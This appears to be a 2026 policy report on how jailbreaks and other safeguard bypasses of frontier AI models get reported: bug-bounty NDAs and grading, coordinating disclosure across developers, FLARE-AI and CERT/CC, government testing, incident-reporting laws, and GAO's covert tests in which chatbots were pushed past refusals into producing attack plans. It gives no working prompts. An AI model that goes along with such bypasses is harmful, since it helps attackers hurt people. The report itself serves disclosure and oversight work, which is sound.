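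Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If a participant published the biology questions, Anthropic could no longer use them as a fair test. The exact prompts may also still work on other companies' models after the first company has fixed its own. But disclosing that a jailbreak existed, or that the company took four months to fix it, would help the public judge the company while giving attackers little. An NDA that covered only the prompts, harmful answers and test questions would prevent most of the danger of disclosure.

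The second complaint is about grading. Anthropic sets the biology reward at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric, and pays less for a lower grade. OpenAI's standard is easier to check. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt that got the model to answer five questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Participants could see whether moderation had been triggered, though OpenAI still judged the answers.

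A finder whose technique works on several companies' models may have difficulty reporting it to all of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether the two bounties' NDAs allow a participant to warn other developers. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers its computer systems, encourages finders to send a separate report to every affected AI company. This is clearer, but leaves the finder to do all the reporting. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

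Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from answering. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help a plaintiff prove negligence. They add that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favor of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later withdrew its support.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, since an overworked safety team would produce the same silence. Ignoring a report also gives a company limited legal protection, because the finder keeps a dated copy and can show that the company received a warning and did nothing.

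Their claim that a finder outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a biological jailbreak is too strong in Anthropic's case. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal biology jailbreaks, and the company's general policy gives an email address for jailbreaks of any kind, so a finder who refuses the NDA can still warn Anthropic. The claim is more accurate for the companies that offer only a feedback button or a mailbox that nobody answers.

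### Reasons for keeping channels narrow

Developers have good reason to forbid publication before a fix, since attackers could use the technique at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree, and write that a powerful jailbreak isn't safe to post openly. The disagreement is about what a finder may say after the fix. Publishing the full technique is still risky at that point, because a fix for a jailbreak is seldom complete and open-weight models that share the weakness will keep it.

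A strict NDA can also lead a researcher who won't sign it to post the finding on social media, where the developer learns of it at the same time as attackers. When OpenAI opened its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, mostly criticised the secrecy. One said the work suited their interests but that an NDA was a lot to ask. These comments suggest that some capable researchers stay away, though they don't show how many.

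An open channel may also fill up with worthless reports, which AI makes very easy to write. GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bug bounty into a public and a private scheme in July after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Jailbreaks draw trivial reports even more than software flaws do, because anyone who gets a chatbot to swear may think they have found one. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes rude language and information that is easy to find with a search engine.

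Still, a high volume of reports is a better reason to filter them than to refuse them, because a large developer can manage the work of sorting them. If a company received 1,000 reports a month and spent 20 minutes on each, sorting would take about 333 hours a month, or roughly two full-time employees. Requiring evidence could reduce that work. Anthropic's general bounty already requires a working proof of concept and lets staff close unverified AI-written reports. A company could also ask jailbreak finders to show that their technique works on several standard tasks, then use software to repeat the test before anyone read the report.

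Google's objection that jailbreaks need long-term work goes further, because it suggests that reports may not lead to fixes. TechTarget reported that OpenAI gave a similar reason for leaving model safety issues out of its first bug bounty in 2023, saying they were not "individual, discrete bugs". OpenAI now pays $50,000 for a biological jailbreak, so it evidently considers at least some of these reports useful.

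The events of 2026 support both sides. Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique in less than three weeks, but UK AISI kept finding new universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 as OpenAI fixed the earlier ones. Google is probably right that removing the underlying weakness takes years. In the meantime, a developer can block individual techniques once it learns of them.

### One jailbreak, three companies

Suppose a researcher discovers a technique that gets Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to write working exploits. They can report it to Anthropic through its HackerOne programme without signing an NDA. To report it to OpenAI, they submit it to the Safety Bug Bounty and argue for an exception. Google's feedback forms have no space for the method, so the researcher has to look for an employee who works on safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have needed personal contacts to get findings to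 the right teams, and most researchers lack such contacts.

The researcher should contact all three companies on the same day. If each needs 30 days to fix the problem, contacting them one at a time and waiting for each fix would leave the last model vulnerable for 90 days instead of 30.

The researcher also needs one publication date for all three. Suppose Anthropic has a fix after 18 days, OpenAI needs 30, and Google has not replied. If the researcher and Anthropic had agreed to publish as soon as Fable 5 was fixed, attackers could use the technique on Sol for another 12 days and on Gemini for longer. The researcher should propose a common date to Anthropic at the start, perhaps 45 days after the first report, CERT/CC's usual limit for software.

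On day 45 Google still has not answered. CERT/CC would normally publish an ordinary software flaw at this point, partly so that customers could protect themselves, for instance by disconnecting the affected product. Gemini's customers can do much less with a warning. The people in danger are the targets of attackers who use Gemini, and they may not be Google's customers. Full publication would therefore help attackers more than it would help the public.

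The researcher could instead publish a general description, without the prompts, and state how long each company took to respond. This would put some pressure on Google, but it would also tell attackers that Gemini has an unfixed weakness, and a skilled attacker might work out the prompts.

If the same technique also bypasses the biology safeguards, the researcher could earn up to $35,000 from Anthropic and $50,000 from OpenAI, whereas the hacking reports might earn nothing. The money is a reason to sign the bounties' NDAs immediately, even though they could make it a breach of contract to warn Google or publish anything about the technique. A careful researcher would send the hacking reports first, then ask both bounty programs in writing what the NDA would cover before signing.

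### From better NDAs to a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose several changes that each developer could make alone. An NDA would cover harmful answers and full prompts, but let the finder describe the work in general terms once the company had fixed the problem or a set period had passed. It would also let the finder tell governments and other affected developers about the bypass. In the three-company case, the researcher could then accept the biology reward and still warn Google.

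Each developer would also publish its grading rubric, in enough detail that an expert in the field could tell whether a finding met the criteria. A finder who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would count each such decision in published statistics, so that it couldn't repeatedly downgrade findings unnoticed.

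Under one proposal, reporting channels would stay open all year and cover hacking as well as biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. OpenAI has partly done this by making its biology bounty permanent. Anthropic's draft severity scale is a public rubric of the kind proposed, but it covers only hacking.

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse, which would handle a report in four steps:

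1. It checks the finder's identity and has the finder sign a limited NDA.
2. It grades the jailbreak against a rubric that all the leading developers helped to write, and outside specialists check whether the model's answers would really work.
3. It notifies every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, under one embargo. It also helps the developers share fixes, for example by hosting data for training classifiers.
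4. When the embargo ends, it helps the finder publish with credit and pays a reward from money the developers provide. It also publishes statistics on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long each developer takes to fix them.

The clearinghouse would solve most of the researcher's problems in the three-company case. One submission would reach all three companies, one embargo would protect them, and the reward would not depend on whether the jailbreak concerned hacking or biology. Google could still leave the jailbreak unfixed, because the proposal doesn't let the clearinghouse order a fix. But each release of the statistics would make that public, and published statistics are harder to dismiss than one researcher's complaint.

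The plan has weaknesses. Developers would pay for the clearinghouse that grades them, so it would need rules to keep them from influencing its decisions. Identity checks would deter finders who want to stay anonymous. Developers may also dislike telling governments on the first day, since the US government acted against Fable 5 one day after Amazon's chief executive raised the bypass with officials. An independent severity grade might make such government action less likely, but only if the clearinghouse could produce it quickly.

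A similar idea already has industry support for a different problem. On August 4 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 members, proposed a confidential channel called Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), with Nvidia and Cisco among the companies that led the drafting. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) explains that organisations would report security incidents, misbehaviour and near misses involving AI agents, and the alliance would analyse them and notify others. SAFE is for organisations that have had an incident, so it would not easily suit a lone researcher with an unused jailbreak.

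### How FLARE-AI sends a report to CERT/CC

FLARE-AI, the open-source reporting system released in July, provides one part of a clearinghouse. The finder first answers yes or no to whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether child sexual abuse material is involved. The first two answers determine which further questions appear. Because child sexual abuse material can be illegal even to possess, the system does not accept it and directs the finder to the proper authorities.

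The finder then has to fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The system produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the affected model. The finder chooses among them, or downloads the report and sends it themselves. Longpre and colleagues designed the system so that it doesn't require finders to identify themselves and doesn't keep a copy of the report. Keeping no copy avoids a central store of working jailbreaks, though every recipient still gets a copy.

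CERT/CC receives FLARE-AI reports through VINCE, the platform it uses to coordinate software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC experts review each report with the university's AI security response team. If they consider it warranted, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and companies that build on their models. They can also assign a CVE number and publish a note about the flaw.

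Reporting through CERT/CC would help a researcher who can't get an answer from Google, because CERT/CC has experience with unresponsive companies and is harder to ignore. But it can decline a case. A CVE number is also less useful for a jailbreak than for an ordinary software flaw, because customers use it to find out which versions of a product need a patch, and hosted models can change without a new version number.

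FLARE-AI also leaves several of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaints unresolved. It does not grade jailbreaks, pay finders or release anyone from an NDA. Its creators warn that the standard format may favour large companies, which can afford to connect their own systems to it.

### Results since July

Anthropic does not appear to have published any results from the Fable 5 programme by early December, such as the number of submissions, resulting fixes or payments. OpenAI also seems to have published no figures on its biology bounty since the bounty became permanent. Both companies may have received valuable reports and fixed the problems quietly. Anthropic has been more open about a short contest. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the 2025 event, in which outsiders attacked a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

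The evidence on FLARE-AI is similarly thin. Before its release, security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had found. They pointed out confusing terms and missing options, which the developers fixed. This suggests people can use the form, but Longpre and colleagues leave to future work whether it leads more people to report flaws or companies to respond faster.

The number of submissions to Anthropic's programme would be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean either that Fable 5 is hard to jailbreak or that few people want to do difficult unpaid work. The time from report to fix would be more informative, as would the number of finders who asked to publish and how long Anthropic made them wait.

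## What developers and governments tell each other about bypasses

When Amazon's researchers got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, no law required anyone to tell the US government, and officials had no agreed procedure for responding once they knew. Developers and governments still share most information about bypasses through voluntary arrangements. California and the European Union require developers to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. But under all three laws, a bypass that has harmed nobody generally does not count as an incident.

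### Testing before release

Two government bodies, UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's CAISI, do most of the testing. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024. The Trump administration later extended the US programme to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI), as Rozen and Godoy report in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*. Taking part is voluntary in both countries.

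In these tests the government finds the bypasses and reports them to the developer. According to CyberScoop, government testers once found a universal jailbreak of Claude so severe that Anthropic restructured all its safeguards instead of trying to patch them.

A finding's severity is not always clear at first. CAISI initially thought the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 were useless to an attacker, according to OpenAI. It built a working attack only after further analysis, with some help from ChatGPT Agent.

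Anthropic said on the night of the June order that the US government and UK AISI had also helped red-team Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. The testing arrangement did not settle what would happen if someone else found a bypass after the release.

### Anthropic's promise to notify the government

On June 30, the day the export controls ended, Anthropic made commitments to the US government. Before broadly releasing a model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies early access to the model and its safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the government's testers.

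Anthropic also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share the safeguards it builds in response so that agencies can test them independently. Independent testing matters because developers often ship fixes that no outsider has checked, such as OpenAI's fix for UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5.

The promise leaves a lot to Anthropic's judgement. It does not define "significant" or set a deadline, and Anthropic will investigate and triage findings as well as report them. Anthropic considered Amazon's bypass minor, so it could have kept the promise without reporting that finding, and the government would still have heard about it only from Amazon.

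Anthropic could make the promise firmer by tying it to its draft severity scale, for example by reporting anything rated CJS-2 or higher within 24 hours. That rule might still not have covered Amazon's finding, which would be rated CJS-0 based on Anthropic's own comparison with weaker models. Anthropic would also have to report findings whose severity the finder disputes.

OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published a comparable promise. OpenAI has given UK AISI deep access to its safeguards and describes many of the institute's findings in its system cards. Google DeepMind takes part in the US testing programme. But testing agreements mainly cover what the government's own testers find, and most outsiders who find bypasses don't work for a government.

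### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a week before Fable 5's release. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the national cyber director. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can take part voluntarily.

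The clearinghouse coordinates scanning for software vulnerabilities so that participants don't get in each other's way. It also finds and confirms vulnerabilities, decides which repairs are most urgent and helps distribute the patches. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) likewise summarises the clearinghouse's purpose as detecting and patching vulnerabilities.

Section 2(d) does not mention safeguard bypasses. If a jailbroken model found an unknown flaw in ParcelBox, the imaginary file-transfer server, the clearinghouse would handle the flaw but not the jailbreak. Amazon's report would have contained almost nothing for the clearinghouse to handle, because the flaws it described were either already known or planted by the researchers. Anthropic also makes separate commitments to take part in the clearinghouse and to notify officials of jailbreaks.

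Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the NSA director uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The original draft asked for up to 90 days, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

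Thirty days should be enough to find bypasses, since UK AISI often found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 within hours, but it may not be enough to fix them and test the fixes. Section 3 also refers only to access to models, whereas Anthropic promised access to the safeguards too. An agency that receives a model without its safeguards can measure how well the model hacks, but not how easily a customer could get around the safeguards.

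Officials previewed the framework to the leading developers in August. Johnson, writing in CyberScoop, cites media reports that the administration does not plan to make it public. If so, someone who finds a bypass will not be able to check whether it would matter under the government's criteria.

Officials also told the companies that the framework would not include open-weight models, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*. Early testing matters most for these models because nobody can recall them after release. The exclusion may make little difference for Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, since their developers would be unlikely to volunteer them for a classified US test.

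The signed order states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model, although Tech Policy Press reports that some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines.

Ten days later the government used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market. This did not contradict the order, which restricts how agencies may read Section 3 but not their other powers. But it meant a developer could follow the voluntary process and still have its product removed from sale under a different law.

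### What developers tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025. The forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that all six members had joined (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). The agreement is voluntary and covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities unique to the most advanced models.

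A jailbreak that works on several companies' models fits this description well. SpaceXAI and DeepSeek are not members, so the agreement does not provide for warning them about it.

Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, so Amazon had an industry channel for its Fable 5 finding. It is not publicly known whether Amazon used that channel. The finding also reached the White House, which shows that an agreement among companies does not control what a member tells the government. Such an agreement probably shouldn't control this, because a government may need to warn the likely victims of an attack.

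On May 12, 2026, the Forum published a brief called *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Incident reporting normally begins after something has gone wrong, whereas companies can share information about a weakness that nobody has used. A bypass that has caused no harm is therefore a natural subject for information sharing, but often falls outside incident reporting.

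Meserole testified on June 4, two days after Trump ordered the new clearinghouse, and advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, arguing that trusted relationships work faster than new institutions. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole declined to advocate specific measures, but a preference for existing voluntary channels suits the Forum's members.

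Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. Competitors who exchange information and then all delay a product could face accusations of collusion. Export rules can apply to sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague, so an engineer may hesitate to send a detailed account of a bypass to another company's international team.

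Companies also want to know when information they volunteer to an agency could become public. A developer would take a serious risk by reporting an unfixed jailbreak if a journalist could obtain the report through a records request. A clear exemption for unfixed bypasses would remove one reason not to report them. The exemption could end after the fix, so that the public could eventually learn how the company had handled the problem.

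### What the law requires

Three laws cover incidents involving the most capable models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

| Law | What the developer must report | To whom | How fast | Does a harmless bypass count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
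| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same incidents as in California | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Serious incidents" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Not as an incident, but it may require an updated risk report |

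SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve harm: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires no injury, but it concerns a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, so it doesn't cover a user who deceives a model.

The catastrophic category is also limited to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the duty might not apply when a person uses a jailbroken model as an assistant in a very destructive attack.

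Even the extortion campaign that Anthropic reported in August 2025 would probably have fallen below California's reporting threshold. If all 17 known victims had paid $500,000, the top of the usual range, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the threshold. Anthropic published the case anyway, which suggests that voluntary reporting currently reveals more about cyber misuse than the Californian duty would.

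SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. A developer could stay silent about a universal jailbreak, but it would risk a penalty if it knew the jailbreak created such a risk and told the public otherwise. California must also give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, though someone who finds a jailbreak that no one has used would have no incident to report.

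New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that covered critical failures of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model, if these provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak of a model that was good at hacking could have met that test before anyone was hurt. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's but kept a shorter deadline.

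The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader than California's in one respect. It includes serious harm to a person's health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, without requiring 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. The harm may also be indirect, so if an attacker used a jailbroken model to shut down a hospital's systems and a patient died, the developer would probably have to report it. A jailbreak that a researcher found but that led to no harm would not count as a serious incident.

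Developers may also have to report a bypass under the EU's code of practice, which they can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories give the AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, and they must update it if they have reason to think the explanation no longer holds. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 might well meet this condition, because Anthropic's case for selling the model depends on its safeguards. But the developer is the first to decide whether a finding is serious enough to require an update.

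Any duty to report bypasses should be limited, because automated testing can produce hundreds of successful attacks in a week, and an agency that received them all would have trouble picking out the dangerous ones. The duty could cover universal jailbreaks of models that the government already considers highly capable, if the jailbroken model can still do serious hacking. UK AISI's findings on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 would probably have qualified, while Amazon's would have depended on how the law treated narrow jailbreaks.

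### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling their developers beforehand. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO to study malicious uses of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated October 16 and released on November 18, reports that each of the four took less than 12 hours to give its investigators feasible plans for attacks.

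*GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that GAO chose the four most used chatbots and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios. The plans were for physical attacks, two with explosives and two on the electrical grid, so the tests provide little direct evidence about cyber safeguards. But they show how a government body behaves when it finds bypasses on its own.

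The safeguards responded every time, with measures that included refusing requests, removing information and suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them with common bypass techniques. Account suspensions therefore did not reliably stop a persistent user. It is unclear how much time or how many accounts the investigators lost to suspensions.

GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and found mistakes. In *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, Mascaro (2026) reports that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the targets. GAO also found that the information was not new, but the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

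ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators ran the test once on each of four platforms and succeeded every time. The tests show that such bypasses were readily available in the spring, but four attempts are too few to give a precise success rate or rank the companies. If every platform had a 47% chance of failing to stop the investigators, all four would still fail about 5% of the time.

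Readers cannot rank the chatbots from GAO's report, which calls them Platforms A to D and does not disclose which one produced which plan. ABC News reports that GAO also removed specific results and information about the models from the public version to prevent misuse. GAO interviewed officials from the companies and shared its findings with them when they asked.

All four companies replied. Mascaro reports that Anthropic took the finding seriously but said it could not verify GAO's results. It did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by lying about a request's purpose. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI said it was working to improve safety with each release.

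Anthropic's reply suggests that it did not have enough detail to reproduce the bypass. GAO may have shared its conclusions without the prompts and answers, or Anthropic may not have asked for everything. Either way, a developer that cannot reproduce a bypass will struggle to show that the bypass has been fixed.

Google's reply is reasonable, since a spring result may not apply to a model released in the autumn. But a newer model can still have an older model's weakness, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. A retest with GAO's techniques would have been a better answer.

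GAO's caution towards the public makes sense because its report concerned mass-casualty attacks, but it could have been more forthcoming with the developers. UK AISI gave each developer its detailed findings in 2024, and GAO could do the same without waiting for requests or for the end of an audit. GAO released its report about seven months after the tests, and it is unclear when each company first learned of the results.

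### When a report should let a government restrict a model

Even a detailed report does not settle whether officials should take a model off the market. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act", and the government relied on emergency discretion that month. Anthropic wants rules set out in law, while the executive order and the Forum's agreement rely mainly on voluntary cooperation.

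The argument for emergency discretion is that officials may have to act before they understand a bypass. In an invented example, suspending a model for a day costs its users $20 million, and a bypass has a 1% chance of enabling $1 billion of damage that day. The expected damage is $10 million, so the suspension costs more than it prevents. If the chance is 5%, the expected damage is $50 million, and the suspension is worthwhile.

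Officials can only guess at this probability in the first hours, but a few days of tests can improve the guess. Uncertainty is therefore a better reason for a suspension of a few days than for one with no end date. The tests are also urgent, because each day without them costs users another $20 million.

Government discretion without clear criteria also affects what people report. If notifying the government of a jailbreak can lead to an order the next day, a developer has a reason to rate the jailbreak as minor and say nothing. A competitor has the opposite incentive, because an alarming report could take a rival's best product off the market. Nobody has shown that either motive influenced the events of June, but a permanent system should not depend on every company ignoring these incentives.

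A process set out in law could reduce both problems by requiring evidence. It might let officials suspend a model for three days, then require them to give the developer a written finding or lift the suspension. The finding could state what help attackers can get through the bypass, how reliably it works and whether they could get the same help elsewhere. The developer would then know what it had to fix, and could ask a court or an independent panel to review the decision.

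Anthropic asks for "a durable, transparent process" that applies equally to all frontier developers. It has an obvious interest in limiting the government's discretion after losing its main product for 19 days. But the binding rules it wants would also restrict its own releases and protect its competitors as much as itself.

The EU already has part of such a process. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and require the developer to reduce serious risks. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue in which the developer offers its own fix, which gives a company more opportunity to respond than Anthropic had on June 12. But the Act does not specify how serious a bypass must be to justify these measures, so the Commission would need a technical standard.

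Technical criteria have weaknesses too. They can become outdated within months as open-weight models improve, and a company can design its safeguards to pass a known test. A legislature is too slow to keep revising the criteria, but it could write the procedure into law and leave the tests to an agency such as CAISI. The agency could update the tests and publish the general criteria while keeping the test questions secret.

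Self-regulation is the fastest option and draws on the people who know the models best. Its record in 2026 is fairly good for ordinary fixes, because Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly changed their safeguards after outsiders reported bypasses. But a voluntary system lets the company that profits from a release decide whether to go ahead with it. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general sale although UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. That decision may have been sensible, but nobody outside the company had to approve it.

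Voluntary channels are probably best for most bypasses, since most need a fix rather than a recall. But a government still needs some power to act when a developer refuses to address a dangerous bypass. That power would be easier to defend if it had a time limit and a duty to produce evidence, which the June order lacked. US lawmakers may soon be able to consider this, as Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, plans to devote one of its first hearings to AI risks and ways to improve safety.
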